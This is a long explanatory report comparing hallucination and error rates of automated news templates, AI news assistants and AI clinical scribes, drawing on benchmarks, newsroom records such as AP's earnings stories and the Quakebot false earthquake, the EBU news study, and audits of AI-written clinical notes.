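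Pooling datasets can create a misleading gap between tasks. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines human-marked outputs from six datasets and reports that annotators marked 29% of words in summaries as hallucinated, compared with 4% in data-to-text, so summarising looks about seven times worse. But one large set of summaries, in which nearly half the words are hallucinated, comes from systems that predate today's language models. Within RAGTruth, where the same six models did both tasks, the figures are 3% for summaries and 4% for data-to-text.

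The error rate also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a system looks up passages and then writes an answer from them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested such systems on questions about civil law and the GDPR, the European data protection law. For one system built on the small model Llama 3 8B, 9.5% of individual claims about the GDPR were wrong or unsupported, but 48% of answers contained at least one such claim. The best system, built on GPT-5, had a hallucination in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil-law answers.

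### The same models on both kinds of task

Tamber and colleagues also tested their models on RAGTruth's data-to-text task, using the same judge. The expanded leaderboard in Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) covers 46 models, counting different settings of one model separately. These five give an idea of the range, and each figure is the share of outputs in which the judge found a hallucination.

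| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth question answering | RAGTruth data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 11% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 39% | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 9% | 4% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% |

Clean data fields do not seem to make language models reliable. Of the 46 models, 34 had more hallucinations on data-to-text (the last column) than on RAGTruth's news summaries, ten had fewer and two had the same number. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also notes that hallucinations are much more common in RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs than in its other tasks.

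The three RAGTruth columns are roughly comparable, since the judge and the rule for choosing sources are the same. But the data-to-text task is open-ended by the definitions used here, because the model must choose what to include, even though much of its input is in labelled fields. It receives data about a local business, including customers' reviews, and has to write an overview with "important details" and the key points of the reviews. According to Huang and Lane, these overviews average 182 words and RAGTruth's news summaries 124. The longer outputs give a model more chances to make a mistake.

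*Faithful by Design* (2026) had three models write free-text summaries of clinical trial records for different audiences. The main failing was unsupported claims, on which the models averaged 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). A single annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs, so the average is rough, but it agrees with the RAGTruth result.

DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to allowing a comparison of the same model on triples and documents. Kochelka and colleagues used the preview version both as a judge and to write sentences from their triples. Kimi K3 gave its English output an average score of 4.98, which by the same arithmetic as before means that between 0.5% and 2% of those outputs had a flaw. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a second-hand copy of Vectara's leaderboard figures from May 2026, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a hallucination rate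 of 8.6% on document summaries.

Length alone could produce what looks like a large effect of the task. If 1.5% of the model's short outputs have a flaw, and a summary contains as many statements as six short outputs, the chance of at least one flaw in the summary is 1 − 0.985^6, or about 8.7%, assuming errors are independent. The graders also differ, and the two versions of the model may too.

These cross-benchmark comparisons are weak evidence, as Llama 4 Scout's results show. The model appears to have done worse on the structured task. Its average score of 4.77 on the triples means that at least 5.75% of those outputs had a flaw, compared with a 4.7% rate of unsupported content on Vectara's 2025 leaderboard. But the triples average covers four languages and counts omissions, which the leaderboard does not count.

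### How much of the gap is the task

On short sets of triples, replacing a template system with a good language model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Lango and Dušek's experts found major hallucinations in 5% of the prompted model's outputs and minor ones in 7%, but none in the program's outputs. The LLM judge found a wider gap on counterfactual triples. But the prompted model is two years old, and part of the gap is due to how well GPT-4.1 wrote the program. Large models from 2026 probably do better, although none of these studies tested one against a template system on the same inputs.

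The choice of language model makes a much bigger difference. On the business overviews, the rate ranges from about 4% for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90% for one of the smallest models. On triples, small models do acceptably in English but fail almost completely in Upper Sorbian. With a small model or a language with few speakers, the system is likely to cause many of the errors, even when the data is clean.

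For a large model in a major language, most of the gap in reliability between an earnings story and a document summary probably comes from the task. The structured task is probably easier because a sentence written from triples is short and the model doesn't have to decide what to leave out. The labelled fields themselves don't seem to be the reason, since models also invent things when they write freely from fields. No benchmark here separates the effect of length from the effect of selection. A test could do so by giving one model the same records twice, asking it first to express everything and then to select what matters, and having the same people grade outputs of equal length.

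## Automated news stories and AI news answers in use

Newsrooms can't choose their inputs the way researchers can in a controlled test. Template systems have written news stories for more than a decade, and many readers now ask AI assistants about the news. Most of the evidence on templates comes from the publishers that use them and the companies that sell them, while the evidence on assistants comes from journalists who checked thousands of answers.

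### The Associated Press record

Until 2014, AP reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter and did the calculations by hand. Lou Ferrara, an AP managing editor, began testing automation in December 2012, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, but the system was not ready for live results until the summer of 2014. Reporters then compared each draft with the company's press release, checking for errors from misspellings to wrong sums, and identified the cause of each bug. Editors checked every story in the first live quarter, as Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes. In October 2014, AP began sending stories straight to customers, most of them without review. It was producing 3,000 a quarter by January 2015 and more than 4,000 by the end of that year, according to Nieman Lab, which puts the earlier handwritten total at 400 rather than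 300.

White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, interviewed Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge of the project. Patterson said that testing had revealed "a fair number of errors", but that mistakes had become rare and almost always came from a number someone had entered wrongly at the start. She also said that AP had made far more errors when people wrote the stories. Automated Insights, the software company, made the same claim in *Automation Helps AP Publish 10 Times More Earnings Stories* (2015). Later that year Patterson told Nieman Reports that only two published errors had come from the algorithm.

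These are statements by the publisher and its supplier, and neither gave an error rate. Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. The Associated Press had invested in Automated Insights, so it had a financial interest in the software's success. In *How computers are now writing business news stories*, Armstrong (2016) quotes AP's business editor, Lisa Gibbs, on "a bit of an audit" that looked for small errors after one round of results, but does not report the audit's findings.

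The claim that errors fell is still plausible. Tom Kent, AP's standards editor, told Nieman Reports that reporters under pressure could confuse revenue with income or get a calculation wrong. Software that reads labelled fields doesn't make mistakes like these.

The figure of two errors is less informative than it looks because it leaves out errors caused by bad data. At 3,000 stories a quarter, AP would have published about 12,000 in the first year, so the two errors it counted would be one in 6,000 stories. But it isn't always clear whether the data or the algorithm caused an error. AP blamed the data for its false story about Netflix, because the feed had not adjusted for the share split. Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automated Content Production*, blames an algorithm that could not account for a split. Either way, readers saw the same false story, which also said that Netflix had missed analysts'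 forecasts. AP corrected it, but uncorrected copies stayed on other sites.

The count also includes only errors that someone noticed. In 2015 AP's staff always added their own reporting for 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories about another 220. That left roughly 3,000 stories a quarter that nobody at AP read before publication, most of them about smaller companies. Many people follow Netflix and could see that its shares had not collapsed, but a wrong profit figure for a small manufacturer might never reach a reader who knows the right one. Such an error could still do harm, because people seem to act on these stories. Nieman Lab describes a study in which trading in companies' shares increased after AP began covering them automatically.

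An outside auditor could estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of stories with the companies' filings. If 300 stories contained no errors, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 stories without an error, or roughly one quarter's output. The work is manageable because each story contains only a few figures and the filings are public.

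AP also kept errors down by limiting what the stories covered. Other customers of Automated Insights had the software explain the factors behind a trend, but AP left such analysis out because it worried about accuracy. According to Gibbs in Fanta's *Putting Europe's Robots on the Map* (2017), AP had avoided comparing new figures with historical ones for the same reason. Producing clean data also took human work. Analysts at Zacks built the feed from official filings, share prices and press releases, and someone had to update it whenever a company merged or changed its name. So AP's record, if it is as good as AP says, was achieved on a narrow task with people maintaining the inputs.

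### Other publishers' automated stories

Other publishers give similar accounts. Fanta surveyed 15 news agencies in 2017 and found that nine used automated writing, mostly for finance and sport. Reuters was publishing 950 alerts and 400 stories a day without human review, and at least four other agencies also published some automated material without review. Their editors argued that reviewing every story would remove much of the benefit of automation and that well-designed software was very accurate. Fanta relied on what the agencies said and did not examine the stories.

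*Diario Huarpe*, a local news outlet in Argentina, publishes about 250 automated football reports and 3,000 weather reports a month. Its special projects manager says in Reuters Institute's *How a local paper in Argentina uses AI* that the reports now need little or no editing. Staff had worked with the supplier, United Robots, to compare early drafts and correct problems such as confusion between the San Francisco in the paper's own province and another elsewhere in Argentina. Diakopoulos reports how many subscriptions the Swedish publisher MittMedia gained from its automated stories about property sales. Neither account gives an error count.

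ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, used a template system to write profiles of 52,000 American schools. One of its editors told Nieman Reports that most of the first drafts contained errors, usually because data had ended up in the wrong part of the story. This happened even though staff had already spent months correcting the data. Editors marked up the drafts and developers changed the code until the editors trusted the results.

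In all of these accounts, template systems make many mistakes at first and fewer once people have read the drafts and fixed the rules. Helen Vogt of NTB, the Norwegian news agency, told Fanta that an algorithm won't repeat a mistake once someone has corrected it. But a correction fixes only the fault that someone found, and a new fault can produce much the same false story.

### An earthquake from 1925

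On 29 June 1925 an earthquake in the Santa Barbara Channel, off California, destroyed several buildings and killed 13 people. In June 2017 researchers at the California Institute of Technology used new information to correct the earthquake's location in the US Geological Survey's records. The Survey's web pages updated correctly, but in its email system the year changed from 1925 to 2025, and on 21 June the system sent an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake. Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* template system that had written up three false earthquakes in 2015, turned the alert into a story. The newspaper published it, and an automated tweet also went out.

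The evidence against the earthquake was easy to find. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* recounts that millions of people would have felt a real one of that size, but nobody had posted about feeling anything. The earthquake never appeared as a new event on the Survey's website. The alert gave a date eight years in the future and carried a warning that no seismologist had reviewed it. The newspaper marked its story as wrong that afternoon and deleted the tweet.

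Quakebot could have stopped the story with a simple check that the earthquake's stated time was within, for example, the hour before the alert arrived.

| Alert | Arrival time minus earthquake time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real earthquake five minutes ago | 5 minutes | Continue |
| The 2017 alert, dated 2025 | about −8 years | Stop |
| The same alert with the correct year, 1925 | about 92 years | Stop |
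| The false Californian earthquakes of May 2015 | a few minutes | Continue |

The rule would have worked even if the email system had kept the right year. It would not have caught the 2015 errors in the last row, because the dates were current and only the location and size were wrong. Catching those errors requires a second source. Diakopoulos identifies reliance on a single feed as the weakness behind both failures.

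A spokesperson for the newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication, and that the posts rely only on the Survey's information. An editor may have compared this draft with the alert and found that the two agreed, or someone may have skipped the review. Either way, the newspaper's stated review process didn't stop a story that comparing two dates would have stopped.

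The Survey added a step in which a person must confirm such alerts. This protects everyone who uses the alerts, but the newspaper still depends on the Survey to catch the Survey's mistakes. NTB was more cautious with its football software. According to Diakopoulos, it decided not to generate a story when a match had some exceptional feature. This only works if people have foreseen which features count as exceptional. According to Nieman Reports, when AP's system wrote about Netflix, it had no warning for an implausible fall in a share price. By 2019, Diakopoulos found, AP had a check that alerted an editor to wild anomalies, such as a 90% fall.

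iMediaEthics also quotes a report by the technology site Gizmodo that called the 2017 story Quakebot's first known major error. The false stories of 2015 had apparently made little impression. If a journalist looking for earlier failures can miss three published ones, a clean reputation is weak evidence that a system has made few errors.

### What journalists found in AI assistants' answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a BBC-led study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Every broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, chosen from real audience questions, and could add its own. Each question came with a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

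Journalists then rated each answer on its accuracy, its sources, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant that the source didn't have, and whether it gave enough context. For each criterion, they could record no issue, some issues or significant issues. They rated more than 3,000 answers, and the main results come from the 2,709 answers to core questions.

Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI news answers they checked. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. When minor issues are included, 81% of answers had a problem.

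| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini has a large effect on the headline figure. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue. An answer with a sourcing issue might still be true but have no link, or link to a page that doesn't support it. The accuracy figure is closer to an ordinary error rate, and it was similar for all four assistants, at 18% to 22%.

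Many of the errors came from old information. In late May 2025, several assistants said that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot said so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. In another answer, Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Quakebot also presented an old event as current, but the mistake is harder to prevent in an assistant. Quakebot's stories are always about something that has just happened, so one rule about dates covers them all. An assistant can't reject every old article, since one may be the best source for where someone was born, so it has to judge whether the fact could have changed since the article was published.

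Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity listed "key quotes" from the dispute. It had reworded what a union leader said and appeared to have invented a quotation from the city council. A reader would have to search the source for the words to discover this.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU report cites a possible explanation from Kalai and colleagues, who argue that common tests reward guessing. Another possibility is that assistants that search the web find something to say about almost any question.

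### Does the kind of question matter?

The EBU study also offers a comparison of the same systems on different tasks. The following figures show how often answers to a question had a significant issue other than sourcing.

| Question | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
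| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |

The questions about Orbán and a trade war are open-ended, because answering them requires weighing different views and deciding what to include. AI assistants had far more problems with these than with questions that have one settled answer. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since a journalist can find more to object to in a long answer about a disputed subject.

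The Myanmar question, by contrast, has a single number as its answer. But that number rose over several days, and articles from different days gave different totals. The assistants had to work out which was the latest reliable figure, whereas a template system would have received it in a field. A question with a short, definite answer can therefore still be difficult because its inputs are not fixed. Even for the easiest questions in the table, at least about one answer in ten had significant issues, which is far above any rate AP has acknowledged for its earnings stories.

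AP's one in 6,000 and the EBU's 45% count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure a difference in reliability. AP counted published errors that somebody reported and that it blamed on the algorithm. The EBU's journalists looked for problems in every answer and counted missing context as one of them. Many of AP's stories might fail by that standard, since they report that profit rose without explaining why. The figures also come from different systems, not just different tasks. The EBU's accuracy figure is closer to what AP counted, and at a fifth of answers it is so high that templates very probably do better on their own narrow task. Measuring how much better would require a similar audit of template stories.

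The study also had journalists rate only the assistants' answers, so it can't show how a reporter's short replies to the same questions would have scored. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because assistants use their articles and may draw readers away from them. The report calls for publishers to have more control over this. The specific errors it describes are easy to verify, but journalists had to use their own judgement to decide whether an answer had "some" or "significant" issues. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have produced more sourcing problems than an ordinary question would.

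### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a smaller study with the same four assistants in December 2024. Comparing only the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That drop is too large to be due to chance alone if the answers are independent, though answers to the same question probably aren't fully independent. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and chance could explain that difference. The clearest gain was in separating opinion from fact, where significant issues fell from 12% to 3%.

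The methods differed between the two rounds. The first included paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used only free ones. If paid versions tend to be better, the real improvement was larger than the measured one. Changes in the questions or in how strictly the journalists graded could have raised or lowered the figures.

The results are also getting old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. The EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), said the organisation was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July 2026, still used the October 2025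 figures. The same report says that 10% of people in a large international survey now use chatbots for news, up from the 7% that the EBU had quoted a year earlier. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. The Stanford study mentioned earlier found that they hardly ever invent references, which would remove one cause of sourcing problems, but they could still rely on real articles that are out of date.

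### Errors in newsrooms

News organisations also make mistakes when their own writers use language models. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. In one, *The New York Times* presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as a direct quotation. The EBU's journalists found similar commission errors in assistants' answers, but this one got through a newspaper's editing process. Even a fair summary of someone's opinion is false when presented as a quotation. An editor who judged only whether the quotation sounded like Poilievre would have had no reason to stop it. Norwegian reporters who check AI summaries of their own articles have an easier task.

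In another case, the *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. The staff became suspicious only when an invoice arrived under a different name. *Wired* had discovered a fake freelance journalist in the same way in 2025.

Some of the cases on the list involve no known factual error. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because a writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT while editing them. *The Sydney Morning Herald* removed an article after the academic who wrote it admitted using AI. Both cases breached policy or readers' expectations, but the articles may have been accurate. A count of the entries would therefore combine broken rules with false quotations and invented authors.

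Even a list made up only of factual errors would not give an error rate, because publishers rarely disclose how many AI-assisted articles they produce. Ten false stories would be 1% of 1,000 articles but 0.001% of a million. Tobitt's list is also incomplete. Tobitt asks readers to send in missing cases, and an error can be listed only if somebody notices it, makes it public and connects it to AI. Large newspapers with many readers and a policy of publishing corrections are likely to appear more often than small sites that quietly edit a page or never learn of the mistake.

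For the same reasons, a growing list doesn't show that AI is becoming less reliable. Newsrooms may be using it more, or readers may have become quicker to suspect it. A shrinking list could mean the errors have become harder to see.

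## Audits of AI-written clinical notes

Researchers can compare a whole clinical note with a recording of the consultation, so they don't have to wait for someone to notice a mistake. They can also have physicians write notes from the same recording as a human baseline. Error rates in these audits range from under 2% to almost 100%, mostly because researchers count different things.

### How a scribe produces a note

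*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how one commercial scribe, Suki, works. The software first fetches patient and appointment details from the electronic health record. It then transcribes the recorded conversation and labels who said what. Finally, language models write a structured note suited to the doctor's specialty. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft.

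Errors can enter at each of these steps, and some enter before the first one. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that scribes tend to miss what a doctor notices in an examination but doesn't say aloud. The software can also mishear words. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, it recorded a skin cream called Cetraben as cetirizine, an antihistamine. It can also attribute one person's information to another. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that recorded an anxiety medicine for the patient when the patient's spouse took it.

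When the language model writes the note, it has to choose what to keep, put it under the right heading, and distinguish plans from things that have already happened. A note that is faithful to the transcript will also repeat the transcript's errors. If the transcript contains "cetirizine" by mistake, the note will too.

### Three scribes, 142 consultations

The note that recorded a physical examination for a telephone call comes from the most detailed of these audits. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The set consisted of 57 British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American appointments, and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, and the total was 565 notes.

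Fox and colleagues then used language models to look for errors in three stages.

| Stage | Candidate errors left |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 searches each note twelve times, eleven times for one kind of error and once for anything else | 13,678 |
| The same model discards those it considers unimportant | 5,898 |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each try to refute the rest, and a third model decides when they disagree | 618 |

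The 618 verified findings include many duplicates, because several searches could turn up the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors, though another way of grouping them gives 352 to 529. Duplicates don't affect the main result that 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one verified failure.

Failures appeared in 21% of notes from one scribe and in 40% and 42% of notes from the other two. These rates aren't a fair ranking, because the first scribe received a written transcript and the others worked from audio. The researchers' own scripts didn't inflate the overall rate, although 30 of the 40 contained deliberate traps. Notes on the scripts had failures less often than notes on the British consultations (43%).

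None of the scribes had access to a patient record, though many clinics would connect one. Without it, they sometimes invented a name or a sex for the patient, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Excluding both kinds of error lowers the rate to 24.8%. A connected scribe's rate might be higher than that, because a record would not prevent every error of these two kinds, or lower, because it might prevent some others.

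### What went wrong in the notes

The largest group of failures, with 111 findings, involved allergies and medicines. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a later doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

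Invented identities were the next group, with 93 findings. When a man introduced himself as John Smith, the scribe wrote "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient's name was inaudible, it wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In both cases, as with the aspirin allergy, the scribe filled a gap with a specific detail when it could have left a blank.

In 53 findings, all from one scribe, the note left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for it but not the diagnosis. Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. They recorded a heart tracing as done in clinic that day when reception had yet to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

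The invented examinations account for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors, from ten consultations and two of the three scribes. In each case the transcript shows that no examination took place. Fox and colleagues can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations were also remote. These errors matter because a patient's description of a rash over the telephone is weaker evidence than a doctor's observation of it, and a colleague who reads the note later can't tell that the examination section contains only the patient's description.

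### Who checked the findings

Language models both searched for errors and reviewed the candidates, so Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. The first, the study's physician author, agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings. The second, who had no part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12. However, the clinicians also called all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rated important and then rejected genuine errors. They accepted 45 of the 46 items in total, so either almost all the items were real errors or clinicians tend to agree when asked whether a possible error is real.

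Lead author Sebastian Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, and they declare that they build evaluation tools commercially. A company in that business gains if buyers believe that scribes make many errors and that measuring them takes skill, and the study's two main results support those beliefs. However, the strict review lowered the count, and the measurement didn't use any Composo product. Fox and colleagues also published their prompts, their code and all 618 findings with the matching transcript evidence. They withheld the notes and the names of the scribes, citing the products' terms of service, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the published figures for each scribe.

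### The same notes under different reviewers

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their method affected the error count. They had a model review the same 1,295 candidate errors, drawn from 115 of the notes, under different instructions. The strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate if it could defend the note on any ground, such as paraphrase, reasonable inference or lack of clinical importance. The lenient instruction told it to accept any candidate, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

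| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%, and changing only the model roughly doubled the share of notes with a failure. The scribes' work was the same throughout, so an auditor could accurately report that 28% or 97% of these notes fail, depending on the audit's setup.

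The strict figure is useful for judging how often a note contains an error that is hard to dispute, while the lenient figure is closer to how often an editor would want to change something. Neither is the true error rate. A person reading the notes unaided would probably object to fewer than 97% of them, because the lenient reviewer started with an average of 11 suspected errors per note and only had to accept one. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians reading the same notes unaided found them in 6.2%.

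The instruction affects some kinds of error much more than others. Under the strict review, the models upheld 32% of candidate errors in doses or measurements but only 6% of candidate omissions, which are more a matter of judgement. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that, in a quarter of them, the note stated the fact somewhere else. A doctor who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" may well count it as missing if it appears only in the patient's history.

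This helps explain why audits disagree about which errors AI scribes make most often. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers, but 23% in Fox and colleagues' census. The models that counted errors for the census may also have missed some omissions, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by the same lead author, reports that LLM judges do little better than chance at detecting them.

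### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The lowest published error rates come from audits that count errors per sentence. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that language models wrote from transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for claims that the transcript didn't support, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant information that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

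Dividing by the number of notes makes the results easier to compare with other audits.

| | Hallucinated sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors, average per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

An average note had 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853^29) would contain at least one. If no note had more than one, the share would be 42%. Assuming independence for omissions too, the same formula suggests that about 98% of notes left out at least one relevant sentence. Errors probably cluster, which would make the 35% and 98% figures smaller.

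So 1.47% and 31.3% are compatible. Asgari and colleagues drew their consultations from the same British collection as Fox and colleagues, who found failures in 43% of the three commercial scribes' notes. The two results measure different things, because Fox and colleagues counted omissions as well as false statements and applied a much stricter test of what counts as an omission.

The 1.47% figure combines 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures, each covering 25 consultations, so it isn't the error rate of any particular system. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another required the model always to state whether the patient had allergies and to put only signs, not symptoms, in the examination section. Its 25 notes contained one major hallucination and ten major omissions. Fox and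 colleagues describe the study as affiliated with a scribe supplier.

### Physicians reviewing their own notes

Taylor and colleagues studied notes from real appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short survey on 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of those 356 notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they reported that the scribe had misattributed a real statement or included one it should have left out. About a third of the surveyed notes had at least one problem.

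That is almost the same as Fox and colleagues' 31.3%, but the match doesn't confirm either figure. The physicians had been in the room and knew what they would have written, including things they had never said aloud, so they could report omissions that no comparison with a transcript would reveal. But they reviewed the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the appointment, without a transcript. They spent a median of 38 seconds on the survey, and they had volunteered to try the technology early. These conditions probably led them to miss some errors, while Fox and colleagues' strict reviewers rejected much that a doctor would have accepted.

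### How physicians' own notes compare

Physicians also make mistakes in their notes, so an AI error rate of one in three needs to be compared with a human rate. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that human notes contain on average at least one error and four omissions, and say they reduced major errors in AI notes below the human rate. That comparison is weak because different people counted the errors in the AI and human notes, and the human figure doesn't separate major errors from minor ones.

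In three studies of discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, the same people reviewed AI and human versions without knowing which was which. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The language model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82. Reviewers still rated the two sets about equally for overall quality, because the model's summaries were more concise and coherent.

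*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries in a Dutch hospital. Reviewers found no significant difference in correctness, but the AI summaries were less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors in New York edited summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a large language model had drafted them. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors who judged the edited versions found the model's more complete but also more likely to contain invented information.

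The language models invented more information or made more errors than physicians in two of these studies. The physicians' summaries were more complete in two studies and less complete in the third. They still averaged nearly two errors each, so most would fail a lenient review.

For consultations, the results depend on who writes the human notes that the AI notes are compared with, and how. Palm and colleagues, most of whom worked for Suki, the company that makes the AI scribe they tested, had specialists write notes from 97 recordings. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They still preferred the AI notes somewhat more often and rated them as more thorough. The researchers excluded recordings with audio too poor to transcribe, so the ones they used were easier than average.

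In a study for the US Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy, clinicians' notes scored higher than those of AI scribes for all five simulated appointments. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the appointments, and 30 raters scored the notes. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives some of the scores out of 50. In a case with background noise, the clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3. In a chest pain case, the clinicians averaged 42.2 and the scribes 34.8. In the two cases where speakers had accents, the difference was too small to rule out chance, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*.

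In both of these studies, the clinicians worked from a recording, with no patient to look after. Doctors do less well when they write notes during an appointment. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Australian general practitioners see four simulated patients and write up their notes as usual. The doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the four scribes' averages ranged from 40 to 45. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic. The scribe scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians 34.6, mainly because the scribe's notes were better organised and more thorough. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate.

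These last two samples are small, and the overall difference in the Australian study could be due to chance. The raters there also disagreed widely, with one giving the doctors' notes an average of 27 and another 46. Their definition of hallucination also counted against the doctors, because it covered anything the transcript didn't support. This included a note of which blood tests to order when the doctor had only told the patient "let's get some blood tests done". The doctor knew which tests were needed, so the note was right, but a scribe writing the same thing would have been guessing.

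For a clinic deciding whether to buy an AI scribe, the relevant baseline is the notes its doctors write on a normal day. Compared with those, AI scribes seem to produce fuller notes with somewhat more false statements. Noise or a bad microphone could easily reverse the overall judgement of which notes are better.

### Medication lists from video

Writing a medication history is a more structured task than writing a consultation note. The history records the patient's name, date of birth and allergies, and the same five fields for every medicine, including its strength and how often the patient takes it. The input is still a conversation, but a pharmacist can mark each field right or wrong.

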